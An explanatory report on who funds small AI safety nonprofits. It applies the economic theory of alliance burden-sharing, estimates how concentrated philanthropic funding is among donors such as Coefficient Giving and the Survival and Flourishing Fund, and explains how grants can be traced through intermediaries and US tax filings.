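# Philanthropic Donors Behind Small AI Safety Organizations: Burden-Sharing and Independence

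## What does it mean for a small organization to contribute more than its share to AI safety?

AI safety is work to prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from artificial intelligence, including catastrophes that could kill very many people. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), do part of this work, as do governments and universities. Small grant-funded nonprofits do much of the rest, and because they work on little else, they can seem to contribute far more than their size would suggest. But a few very rich people pay for much of the nonprofits' work, chiefly Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype. If the donors are the real contributors, AI safety may fit a well-known economic theory about who pays for shared benefits, and we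 have reason to ask how freely the nonprofits can speak.

### Public goods and free-riding

Economists classify goods by whether they are excludable, meaning the owner can keep others from using them, and whether they are rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves less for the next. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) gives international examples: an oil reserve is both, a satellite network is only excludable, and ocean fish are only rivalrous. A good that is neither, such as a stable climate or the eradication of a disease, is a public good.

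A lower risk of AI catastrophe passes both tests as a public good. If a research group finds a reliable way to stop models from deceiving their operators, and developers adopt it, people in Chile and California are all safer, and neither group's safety reduces the other's. Nobody can withhold the benefit from those who did not pay. This encourages free-riding, or enjoying a public good while leaving others to pay for it. As Blomquist and colleagues explain, a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures but captures only part of the benefit, so markets may supply too little safety, and nations and research institutions have a similar reason to wait for someone else to act.

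The public good here is lower risk, but much of what goes into producing it is private. Blomquist and colleagues point out that computing power, research money and specialized staff are all rivalrous and excludable. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which gives a company or a state a reason to keep them secret.

AI companies share a strong interest in safety but are also tempted to free-ride. One developer's carelessness could ruin the whole industry, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), yet each firm can gain by cutting corners while its competitors bear most of the consequences. Many harms also fall on people outside the industry, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats this as a market failure that leaves companies with too little incentive to reduce risk. States face a similar choice between advancing their own AI industries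 and adopting safety measures that might slow them, especially if they think other states are not adopting such measures. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the general pattern, in which each actor benefits when others invest in safety and would prefer to leave the investment to them.

Self-interest can lead competitors to cooperate on safety. Boeing and Airbus share safety information, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends similar cooperation on AI where an advance in safety gives little competitive edge. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when two profit-seeking AI firms would voluntarily slow down. Each firm picks a speed of development between 0 and 1, while a safety threshold rises at a constant speed *g* that is less than 1. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms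 risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The profits of two evenly matched firms therefore grow at α − β if both race at full speed, and at *g*(α − β) if both keep pace with the safety threshold. Keeping pace is better for both once the effective hazard, roughly the average risk of disaster that comes with racing, exceeds the difference, (1 − *g*)(α − β).

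Even then, the firms may race. Over a middle range of hazards, racing and pacing are both equilibria, meaning that neither firm can do better by changing course alone, so two firms that would gain from slowing down together can keep racing. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the hazard is high. The model also assumes that the safety threshold rises by itself, at no cost to either firm. In reality, somebody has to pay for the research that raises it, and burden-sharing is the problem of how that cost is divided among those who benefit.

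### Why the largest member should pay the most

The standard theory of burden-sharing comes from the study of military alliances. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) asked why the United States spent a larger share of its income on defense than its NATO allies did, although the European members were closer to the front line. They thought ordinary national interest could explain the difference, which some people attributed to American moral superiority.

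They imagine two allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, which face the same prices for defense. Suppose that on its own Big Atlantis would buy 10 units and Little Atlantis 4. If both still bought that much after forming an alliance, they would share 14 units, and each would value the last unit at less than it cost. Big Atlantis would cut back until the total fell to 10, where the last unit is just worth its price to Big Atlantis. Little Atlantis would then have 10 units, more than the 4 it was willing to pay for, so it would buy none. The only stable outcome is for Big Atlantis to buy all 10 units.

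This case is extreme because it ignores that free defense leaves Little Atlantis with more money, some of which it might spend on defense. A weaker version of the result holds even when we account for this. Suppose two countries have identical tastes and incomes per head, but one has twice the population and provides exactly twice as much defense. Each country should keep buying defense until the amount it would pay for one more unit equals the cost of that unit. Both enjoy the same total, but the bigger country would pay twice as much for the extra unit because it has twice as many people to protect. The two amounts can't both equal the same cost, so either the bigger country will want to buy more or the smaller one will want to buy less, and their contributions won't stay proportional to their populations.

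The alliance as a whole also ends up with too little defense. Members would reach the best total by adding defense until the combined amount they would pay for another unit equals its cost. But each member considers only what another unit is worth to itself, so it stops sooner.

In this theory, the "larger" member is the one that places the higher absolute value on the good. Olson and Zeckhauser caution, in the version they wrote for the RAND Corporation, that this value need not match national income. If two allies are equally rich, the one more worried about the enemy, whether for geographic, historical or ideological reasons, will pay a larger share of the costs than it receives of the benefits.

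They nevertheless used national income to measure size in their test, reasoning that a larger economy will usually have more at stake. They ranked 14 NATO members by gross national product (GNP) and by the percentage of it spent on defense in 1964. Eight of the 14 appear below.

| Country | GNP, 1964 (billions of dollars) | Defense budget (% of GNP) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 569.03 | 9.0 |
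| Germany | 88.87 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 79.46 | 7.0 |
| France | 73.40 | 6.7 |
| Italy | 43.63 | 4.1 |
| Denmark | 7.73 | 3.3 |
| Portugal | 2.88 | 7.7 |
| Luxembourg | 0.53 | 1.7 |

The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two rankings matched perfectly and 0 if they were unrelated, was 0.490. A second data set, for 1960, gave 0.635. Both are statistically significant at the 5% level. Portugal is the obvious misfit. Olson and Zeckhauser explain that small members have a reason to spend more when they get private benefits from the spending. Portugal was fighting an independence movement in Angola, so much of its army served Portugal's own purposes.

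Besides NATO's armies, they looked at the United Nations and foreign aid. Across 97 UN members, richer countries tended to come closer to paying their assessed contributions, or to exceed them by more (a correlation of 0.404). The results for foreign aid were mixed. The correlation was strong for 1960 (0.770) but weaker for 1962 (0.439), and the 1962 result was not significant with only 12 donor countries.

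Their most telling comparison involves NATO's shared infrastructure, such as pipelines and supply depots. Members negotiated a fixed percentage of the cost for each country, so every member paid part of any addition. The theory predicts that large members' tendency to contribute disproportionately should weaken or vanish under such a rule. Among the same countries, it reversed, with a correlation of −0.538 between national income and the share of income spent on infrastructure. The comparison is imperfect because the facilities stood in continental Europe and brought the host countries, mostly smaller members, foreign exchange and eventually ownership.

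Fourteen countries are a small sample, and a correlation between size and spending does not prove that the small allies spent less *because* the United States spent more. Later economists who repeated the exercise found little sign of the pattern after 1967, though it reappeared after 2002. The theory is better treated as a guide to what to expect, and to which departures need explaining, than as a law.

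### Why small AI safety groups look like an exception

In burden-sharing, a participant overcontributes when its share of the cost exceeds its share of the resources or the benefit. Olson and Zeckhauser expect large members to overcontribute, but in AI safety small organizations seem to do so.

Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the development of advanced AI, is a fair example. In its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), it asked for $3.9 million for an expanded budget to June 2027, or $2.4 million for its baseline budget alone. The additional money would go to researchers, fellowships and events, all of which serve its mission. By contrast, a frontier developer also has to train commercial models, serve customers and sell subscriptions.

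It is hard to say how much of a developer's effort goes to safety, and the available figures measure different things. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing power. Safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. This figure covers one week at one company and excludes salaries and the computers that answer customers' queries, so it cannot be treated as a share of income. OpenAI has said that its new safety monitoring requires about 20% in additional computing power, as Constantin (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, but this figure covers only one safeguard and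 excludes safety research.

Publications are no better a guide. In *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Finke (2026) used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers, and found the safety share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. One commenter replied that the count had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another objected that companies don't publish most of their frontier capabilities work, so counting public papers can't show the true proportion.

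A rough estimate of a developer's safety share is enough for the comparison with nonprofits, because that share is well below 100% on any of these measures, while Forethought's is close to 100%. For Luxembourg, a share like Forethought's would have meant spending nearly its entire national product on NATO.

The order is very different in absolute amounts. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a reading of the company's filing for its public share offering. One percent of that sum is more than 300 times what Forethought asked for. So the claim that small groups do more than their share is about proportions, and it depends on what their contributions are measured against.

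The share of its income that a small organization spends on AI safety is a doubtful measure of whether it contributes more than its share. A defense ministry also spends nearly all of its income on defense, but that doesn't mean it overcontributes to NATO. Its budget is the country's contribution, so the relevant income is the country's. A nonprofit that lives on grants is in much the same position, because its donors chose to fund its work over other uses of their money.

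### The hidden-contributor hypothesis

The hidden-contributor hypothesis is that this reasoning applies to the whole field, and that small AI safety organizations seem to contribute more than their share only because the usual count leaves out their donors.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. When it announced its new name, it described a shift from working primarily with one philanthropic partner to advising several (Coefficient Giving, 2025). That partner is Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, which has no staff of its own, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a grant process that started in 2019 with Tallinn's money. Moskovitz joined it as a second funder in 2026, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026).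 Wealth from frontier AI developers also reaches the field through shareholders who donate and through the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Because Moskovitz's money supports more than one of these funders, a group with grants from two of them may still depend on one person's fortune.

The hypothesis combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. One is that a few donors supply most of the money these organizations spend. Grant records can largely settle this, as far as funders disclose them.

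The further claim that counting the donors removes the exception depends partly on what "size" means. If it means wealth, the test is what share of their fortunes Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn give, and how that compares with the share given by other rich people who would benefit just as much from a lower risk. If it means the value someone places on the good, as it does for Olson and Zeckhauser, a donor who is deeply worried about AI counts as large almost regardless of wealth. But when the only evidence of how much donors value safety is the size of their gifts, the theory fits any outcome. The claim would also be partly wrong if the nonprofits contribute something that no donor pays for, for instance if their staff accept much lower salaries than a developer would offer them.

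Another claim is that the donors' dominance limits the independence of the groups they fund. Olson and Zeckhauser saw a similar danger at the United Nations, where smaller countries' unpaid quotas raised the American contribution to a level that they thought threatened the organization's independence. They also noted that an ally may supply additional forces in return for more influence over the alliance's policy. A donor who covers most of a small nonprofit's budget could have at least as much leverage. But the donor may never use it, so a high share of funding does not establish the claim without some sign that the groups study or say different things because of who funds them.

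## Who pays for independent AI safety work, and how concentrated is the money?

The best source for checking whether a few donors supply most of the money is a bulletin from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public. The table shows the bulletin's totals for 13 funders, as last updated on November 1, 2026. Manifund tries to count only the AI safety money from funders that also support other causes, and it describes many of the numbers as best guesses. The table excludes government programs and AI developers' own safety teams.

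| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 ($ millions) | Expected in 2026 ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Adviser to Good Ventures and other donors | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to wealthy donors | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Swiss nonprofit that makes grants and investments | 30 | 100 |
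| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund with more than a dozen donors | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process financed by Tallinn and, since 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform where several donors choose grants together | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
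| BlueDot Impact | Training organization that also makes small grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | 10 |
| Manifund | Public funding platform | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| **Total** | | **566.2** | **1,852** |

In 2025 Coefficient gave 2.6 times as much as all the other funders combined. Manifund expects the total to more than triple in 2026, with Coefficient still giving over half of it. A little of that increase is artificial because the 2025 total leaves out Astralis, which raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months but has not split the sum by calendar year.

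### How firm the smaller totals are

The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is among the firmest, though it is still a forecast. SFF expected its 2025 round to distribute $34.92 million of Tallinn's money (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025), but cautioned that Tallinn might not finalize some grants if they proved difficult or slow to arrange (*SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2025). *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a forum post based on a look through the recipients' websites, puts the AI portion at about $29 million, or 86%, with most of the rest going to biosecurity.

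The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had estimated that all its 2026 rounds together would distribute $20 million to $40 million, but its main round alone ended with recommendations of $63 million, partly because of Moskovitz's money.

Longview's total is harder to establish. In *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, Longview stated that it had directed over $50 million in 2025. A staff member later gave a figure of over $60 million, which Manifund uses, and a job posting from August 2026 gave over $75 million. All three can be true because each is a minimum, but the highest covers everything Longview supports, including work on nuclear weapons. The forecast for 2026 is even less certain. In a summer edition of its bulletin, Manifund forecast $350 million by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website between the new year and June. By November it had switched to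 $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

An adviser may also take a while to distribute the money it raises. Longview's private fund for AI raised $20 million in its first nine months and paid out $11.1 million, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*.

Macroscopic's 2025 figure of around $30 million in grants comes from a short description in EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. The $100 million for 2026 is an upper limit, and not all of it is for AI safety or for grants. The organization's profile on a job site, Idealist's *Macroscopic Ventures*, describes "up to $100M annually in grants and investments" across AI, animal welfare and the dangers of fanatical ideologies.

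The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's own estimate. In June 2026 the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, a program that includes biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people. It had not published a list of these grants by November. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026), an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that the foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026. That sum covers all its programs, including one on curing diseases.

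The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes no annual totals. Manifund's bulletin puts the fund's 2026 total at $40 million, based on private communications, while Manifund's grants database, Trace, estimates $25 million.

### Coefficient Giving's growth

Coefficient's total matters far more than any of these. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, which Coefficient Giving published in September 2026, reports its yearly commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and setting up organizations). Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

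That would be a sixfold increase in two years. The Centre for Effective Altruism estimated total spending on AI safety in 2017 at about $9 million, and the philosopher Toby Ord put spending in 2020 at $10 million to $50 million. These older estimates use different definitions, so they show only the direction and rough size of the change.

Coefficient Giving had not expected to grow this quickly. In March 2026, Alexander Berger warned in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Staff time was scarce, and some teams planned to spend it on creating organizations that could absorb large sums in 2027 and 2028. Six months later, Coefficient was forecasting nearly three times the 2025 total.

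Coefficient gives two main reasons for the hurry. Many experts now expect AI that transforms society to arrive sooner than they used to. Coefficient also expects a wave of new philanthropic money, which organizations can only use well if they start hiring and planning before it arrives. *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) announced a similar expansion in global health, also with Good Ventures and partly in anticipation of other donors.

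Much of the growth comes from very large grants. Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organization led by Geoffrey Irving. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Those three grants come to almost $300 million, close to a third of the expected total for 2026. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. A single grant this large can shift the annual total for the whole field. The Resolution grant equals more than a quarter of what all the funders in the table gave in 2025.

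### Why the public database gives different totals

Manifund uses a figure of $409 million for 2025, while Coefficient reports $351 million. Manifund got its figure by adding up two funds in Coefficient's public grants database. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and the GCR Opportunities Fund (for global catastrophic risks) listed 43 worth $85.0 million.

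The two totals have different scopes. Coefficient describes its $351 million as covering technical safety, security and field-building, and does not mention AI policy. Manifund's total includes every grant in both funds, so it may include some money for catastrophic risks other than AI.

The database is also incomplete, which lowers its totals. Coefficient's $351 million for three kinds of AI work is more than the database shows for the entire Navigating Transformative AI Fund, so either some of that work is listed under the other fund or some grants are missing. Grants are certainly missing for 2026. When the November bulletin came out, the database showed $286.9 million from the two funds for the year, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. Manifund could not find the Resolution grant, the new Redwood grant or a $10 million grant for an institute that the mathematician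 Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. Adding these three brings the total to about $527 million, half of what Coefficient expects for the year.

Delay probably explains much of this. The database lists an earlier Redwood grant of $36,566,000 from November 2025, as TNW noted, so Coefficient does not keep its support for Redwood secret. Entries also change after they appear. During two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because Coefficient moved grants to another year or category. But some grants may never appear, and Manifund does not know how much Coefficient gives in unpublished grants.

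Coefficient's own series shows growth better because it applies one definition to all three years. The database total is better for comparing Coefficient with other funders, since many of them also pay for policy work.

### Calculating the concentration index

A list of 13 funders can give a misleading impression of variety if one of them gives most of the money. The concentration index corrects for this. Take each donor's share of the total, square it, and add up the squares:

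H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Economists measure how far a few firms dominate a market with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of the firms' shares. The same index can be calculated from donors' shares of funding, and dividing 1 by it gives the effective number of donors. If five donors each give a fifth, the index is 5 × 0.2² = 0.2 and the effective number is five. If one of them gives 80% and the others give 5% each, the index rises to 0.65 and the effective number falls to about 1.5.

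For 2025, Coefficient's share is 409 ÷ 566.2, or 72.2%. Longview has 10.6%, SFF 6.2%, Macroscopic 5.3%, the Tactical Opportunities Fund 2.6%, Schmidt Sciences 1.8%, Manifund 1.1% and the Long-Term Future Fund 0.2%. The squares add up as follows:

0.722² + 0.106² + 0.062² + 0.053² + 0.026² + 0.018² + 0.011² + 0.002² ≈ 0.54

One divided by 0.54 is about 1.8, so the money was slightly more concentrated than if two donors had each paid half. Coefficient's squared share accounts for 0.52 of the 0.54, so the other seven funders barely affect the result.

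Coefficient's expected share falls to 54.0% in 2026, which contributes 0.292 to the index when squared. The OpenAI Foundation adds 0.018, Longview 0.012, and the remaining ten funders a combined 0.008. The total is about 0.33, equivalent to three donors of equal size. Coefficient expects to give far more than before, but its share would fall because the other funders' combined giving would grow faster, from $157 million to $852 million.

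### How much depends on definitions

The index depends mostly on Coefficient's share, so it is highly sensitive to what counts as Coefficient's AI safety giving. The table repeats the calculation with one change at a time.

| Assumption | Coefficient's share | Index | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025, Manifund's figures** | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| Coefficient's own total of $351 million | 69% | 0.50 | 2.0 |
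| Only Coefficient's technical safety grants, $157 million | 50% | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| All of Astralis's first $30 million added to 2025 | 69% | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| McGovern Foundation's $75.8 million added | 64% | 0.43 | 2.3 |
| **2026, Manifund's figures** | 54% | 0.33 | 3.0 |
| OpenAI Foundation at $130 million | 58% | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| Longview at $350 million | 50% | 0.30 | 3.3 |

Replacing $409 million with Coefficient's own figure of $351 million changes little, leaving the field with about two effective donors. The narrowest total, which counts only Coefficient's giving for technical AI safety, has a much larger effect. According to Berger's letter, that giving rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, and using the $157 million figure raises the effective number of donors above three. But this calculation excludes policy and field-building from Coefficient's total while including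 them in everyone else's, so it probably makes the money look more dispersed than it was and is best read as a lower limit on the concentration.

A broader definition of AI safety would bring in new donors. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation committed $75.8 million in 2025 to what it calls AI for public purpose, which would make it the second-largest funder in the table that year. Devex's *McGovern Foundation’s AI grants prioritize institutions over breakthroughs* (2025) reports that the foundation's 149 grants in 13 countries went to projects such as farming advice and better forecasts for medical relief. Most people who work on catastrophic risk would not call that AI safety, and Manifund leaves it out. Someone who cares about the harms AI does today might reasonably include some of it, and would then find the funding less concentrated.

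The count also omits some money that clearly goes to AI safety. Manifund's table leaves out the Future of Life Institute, whose eight grants for 2025 totaled $7.08 million, more than Manifund itself moved. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British safety and security researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years, though the cash value of such a gift is hard to estimate. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that donors also spend on election campaigns, which grant tables do not cover. Most small individual gifts are missing too. Including all this money would lower Coefficient's share unless its own donors provided much of it.

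### Promises and payments

A grant counts in full in the year a funder commits to it, even if the recipient spends the money over several years. BlueDot's 2025 grant from Coefficient was $25.6 million over three years, or about $8.5 million a year. The new grants to Redwood and Epoch also run for two and three years. In a period of rapid growth, commitments therefore exceed what organizations have available to spend. Other rows are calculated differently. The SFF figure counts the grants it recommends, the Astralis figure counts the money it has "mobilized", and the GTR figure is a rough annual share of a €50 million pledge that may last three to seven years.

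This difference may explain why Coefficient Giving's figures for 2026 don't seem to add up. TNW reported that Berger expected it to give away $2 billion across all causes during the year, with about half going to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programs. That leaves around $1 billion for everything else, including AI safety, farm animal welfare, housing policy and biosecurity. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million by September, and that month Coefficient expected to commit over $1 billion to AI safety alone. The figures can both be right if Berger meant payments and the AI safety figure refers to commitments, though one of them may have been out of date.

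If Coefficient's AI giving for 2026 came to $700 million instead of $1 billion, and everyone else's stayed the same, its share would drop to 45% and the effective number of donors would rise to almost four. The other forecasts are just as uncertain. Between the summer and November, Manifund cut its forecast for Longview by $150 million, doubled its forecast for SFF, and more than doubled its forecast for Lightcone Commons. By mid-November, the donors on Lightcone Commons had settled their first round of grants, according to Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy*, but most of the 2026 column was still a forecast. The apparent fall in concentration from 2025 to 2026 is therefore plausible but not yet established.

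### Double counting

Some money appears in the table twice. The Tactical Opportunities Fund made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, whose $5.9 million total also includes them. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026, most of its remaining money went into the first round of Lightcone Commons. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which now makes its own grants. Astralis and Macroscopic are jointly running a $10 million call for proposals, described in Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, and each could count the same money toward its own target.

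Coefficient has also funded Longview. Its records include a general support grant of $15,961,273 from October 2024, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. That grant predates the table, and Longview may have spent the money on salaries and rent instead of passing it on, but it shows how one funder's money can become part of another's budget.

Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture. This seems right for the total, since the clearest cases involve a few million dollars each. For the index, it matters more that the rows are funders rather than donors. Moskovitz's money is in the rows for SFF and Lightcone Commons as well as Coefficient's, and Coefficient directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes.

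These estimates treat Coefficient as a single donor. The index for 2025 would be 0.60 if one person had provided all the other money, and 0.52 if thousands of people had provided it in small gifts. The effective number of donors would be between 1.7 and 1.9, so the 2025 result hardly depends on whose money the smaller funders distribute. For 2026, the same two extremes give 2.0 and 3.4 effective donors.

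Manifund founder Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth both depend heavily on AI. If so, a crash in the value of AI companies could reduce giving by several large donors at once. The index cannot measure this risk.

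## How can an organization's money be traced to the people who gave it?

A list of funders shows who sends the grants, but several funders may be spending the same person's money, as Coefficient Giving, SFF and Lightcone Commons do with Moskovitz's. To test the hidden-contributor hypothesis, we need to identify the ultimate donor, the person or body whose own wealth pays for a grant. We do this by tracing the money back through every intermediary that handled it.

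### The routes money takes

Much of the money for AI safety comes through grants that Coefficient researches and recommends and Good Ventures usually pays. According to Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF*, its US tax return for July 2022 to June 2023, Tuna and Moskovitz each worked there for an average of one hour a week without pay, and the foundation paid an outside company $14.4 million to administer its grants. Recipients normally name Coefficient as their funder, which correctly identifies who chose them but does not always show whose money they received, because Coefficient now advises other donors too.

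With a donor-advised fund, the donor gives money to a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction immediately, and recommends grants from the account later. The sponsor legally owns the money, so the grant formally comes from the sponsor, and the recipient may never learn the donor's name.

Pooled funds mix several donors' money before anyone chooses a recipient. At the Astralis Foundation, for example, no single donor dominates, according to Manifund. We can't trace a grant's dollars to particular donors, so we can only attribute the grant to donors in proportion to what each put in.

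In regranting, the donor lets someone else choose which projects to fund. About 40 people at SFF, known as Speculators, each have a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants. Lightcone Commons has a similar program, described by its founder in *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026). If a "direct grantor" gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round allocates to the project goes back into the grantor's budget. Adding the direct grants to the round's allocations would therefore count that $10,000 twice, although the project receives it only once.

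Finally, a project without its own legal status may use a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that accepts donations on its behalf. Good Ventures Foundation reported giving $500,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality for the "Lightcone project and team" and $769,680 to Effective Ventures Foundation USA for Longview Philanthropy's work on AI policy. A search of recipient names for "Lightcone" or "Longview" would miss both grants.

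A single dollar can take several of these routes in turn. In the same tax year, Good Ventures made four grants totaling $5.87 million to the British and American arms of Effective Ventures for two pooled funds, the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. The return does not show how much went to each fund. In 2026 the Long-Term Future Fund put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If the fund still had any of Good Ventures' money by then, a researcher funded in that round received some of it through a foundation, a sponsor, a pooled fund and a platform, in addition to whatever Moskovitz gave to the round directly.

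### What US tax returns disclose

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, divides charities into private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, and public charities, which have broader support or do certain kinds of work, such as running a school. The two groups have very different duties to disclose their donors.

| Who pays | What the public can learn about its donors | What the public can learn about its grants |
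|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | Names and amounts of large contributors | Every recipient, with the purpose and amount |
| Public charity | Amounts of large gifts, usually without names | US organizations that received more than $5,000 |
| Sponsor of donor-advised funds | The same as for other public charities | The same, but not which donor recommended a grant |
| Person or ordinary company | Nothing | Nothing |

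Good Ventures Foundation's tax return shows how much a private foundation has to disclose. It lists Tuna and Moskovitz as managers who have supplied more than 2% of the foundation's contributions. The foundation received $1.91 billion in contributions during the year, paid out $321 million in grants, and held $5.86 billion at year-end. The grants include $17.9 million to Georgetown University for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, and two grants totaling $9.2 million to the Center for AI Safety. The foundation also had to state whether it had given money to a donor-advised fund that it or its insiders advise, and it answered no.

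Public charities report their large donors to the IRS on a form called Schedule B, but they can remove the names and addresses from the public copy. Most AI safety nonprofits are public charities, so their public returns show how much they received but rarely who gave it. Searching foundations' returns for the recipient's name is usually more productive.

Tracing a gift through a foundation's list of recipients can also fail. Epoch AI's *Funders* page, which lists the larger gifts the research group has received, shows $188,558 from Coefficient in February 2023 and $6.92 million in April 2023. Both dates fall within Good Ventures' tax year, but the foundation's list of recipients has no entry for Epoch. This is probably because Epoch was then a project of Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit that acted as its fiscal sponsor. Alternatively, Good Ventures may have paid later, or the money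 may have come from somewhere else.

Returns also appear late. A foundation whose tax year ends in June can, with an extension, file as late as the following May. If Good Ventures keeps to that calendar, a grant it paid in July 2026 may not appear in a return until May 2028, so we can't yet learn much from the tax records about this year's surge in funding. The records also cover only part of the field, since Astralis is British and Macroscopic Ventures is Swiss.

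### How tax law treats a dominant donor

A charity funded mainly by donations usually has to pass a public-support test to count as a public charity. At least a third of its support over a five-year period must come from the public. A gift from a person or a private foundation counts as public only up to 2% of the charity's total support, with gifts from close relatives counted together. A charity that falls short can still qualify with as little as 10% if it shows it is set up to attract broad support. Otherwise it becomes a private foundation, which faces stricter rules and a tax on its investment income.

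Suppose a nonprofit receives $10 million over five years: $8 million from one private foundation and $100,000 from each of 20 individuals. The 2% cap is $200,000, so only that much of the foundation's money counts as public support. The individuals' gifts are all below the cap and count in full. Public support is therefore $2.2 million, or 22%, so the nonprofit fails the one-third test and has to rely on the more lenient one.

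If the same $8 million instead passes through a pooled fund at another publicly supported charity, the cap does not apply unless the original donor earmarked the money for this recipient. Without earmarking, all $10 million counts as public support, even though one donor supplied 80% of it. The IRS has generally treated grants from donor-advised funds the same way, as gifts from the sponsoring charity, although in 2017 it said it was considering attributing them to the donor. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a nonprofit has many ultimate donors.

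### Calculating a donor's traced share

A donor's traced share of a nonprofit's income is its direct share plus its part of what each intermediary gave:

T = d + a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here *d* is the fraction of the income that the donor gives directly, each *f* is the fraction that comes from one intermediary, and each *a* is the donor's share of that intermediary's money.

Suppose a group receives 4 units of money directly from a donor, 5 from a fund that gets 80% of its money from that donor, and 1 from someone else. The donor's visible share is 4 ÷ 10, or 40%. The donor also supplied 0.8 × 5 = 4 units of the fund's gift, so its traced share is (4 + 4) ÷ 10, or 80%.

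Tracing the money also changes the concentration index. The index is 0.42 for the visible shares of 40%, 50% and 10%, which is equivalent to 2.4 equal donors. If one other person supplies the rest of the fund's money, the traced shares are 80%, 10% and 10%. The index then rises to 0.66, and the effective number of donors falls to 1.5.

For longer chains, we multiply the shares along each path and add the results. If the donor supplies half of a foundation's money and the foundation supplies 80% of the fund's, the donor's part of the fund's gift of 5 is 0.5 × 0.8 × 5 = 2.

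Often nobody outside the fund knows how much of its money came from the donor. We can still calculate limits by assuming first that the donor supplied none of the fund's money, then all of it. In the example, this gives a traced share between 40% and 90%. A range that wide is not very informative, but reporting it is more honest than treating the fund as an independent donor, which amounts to assuming the lower limit.

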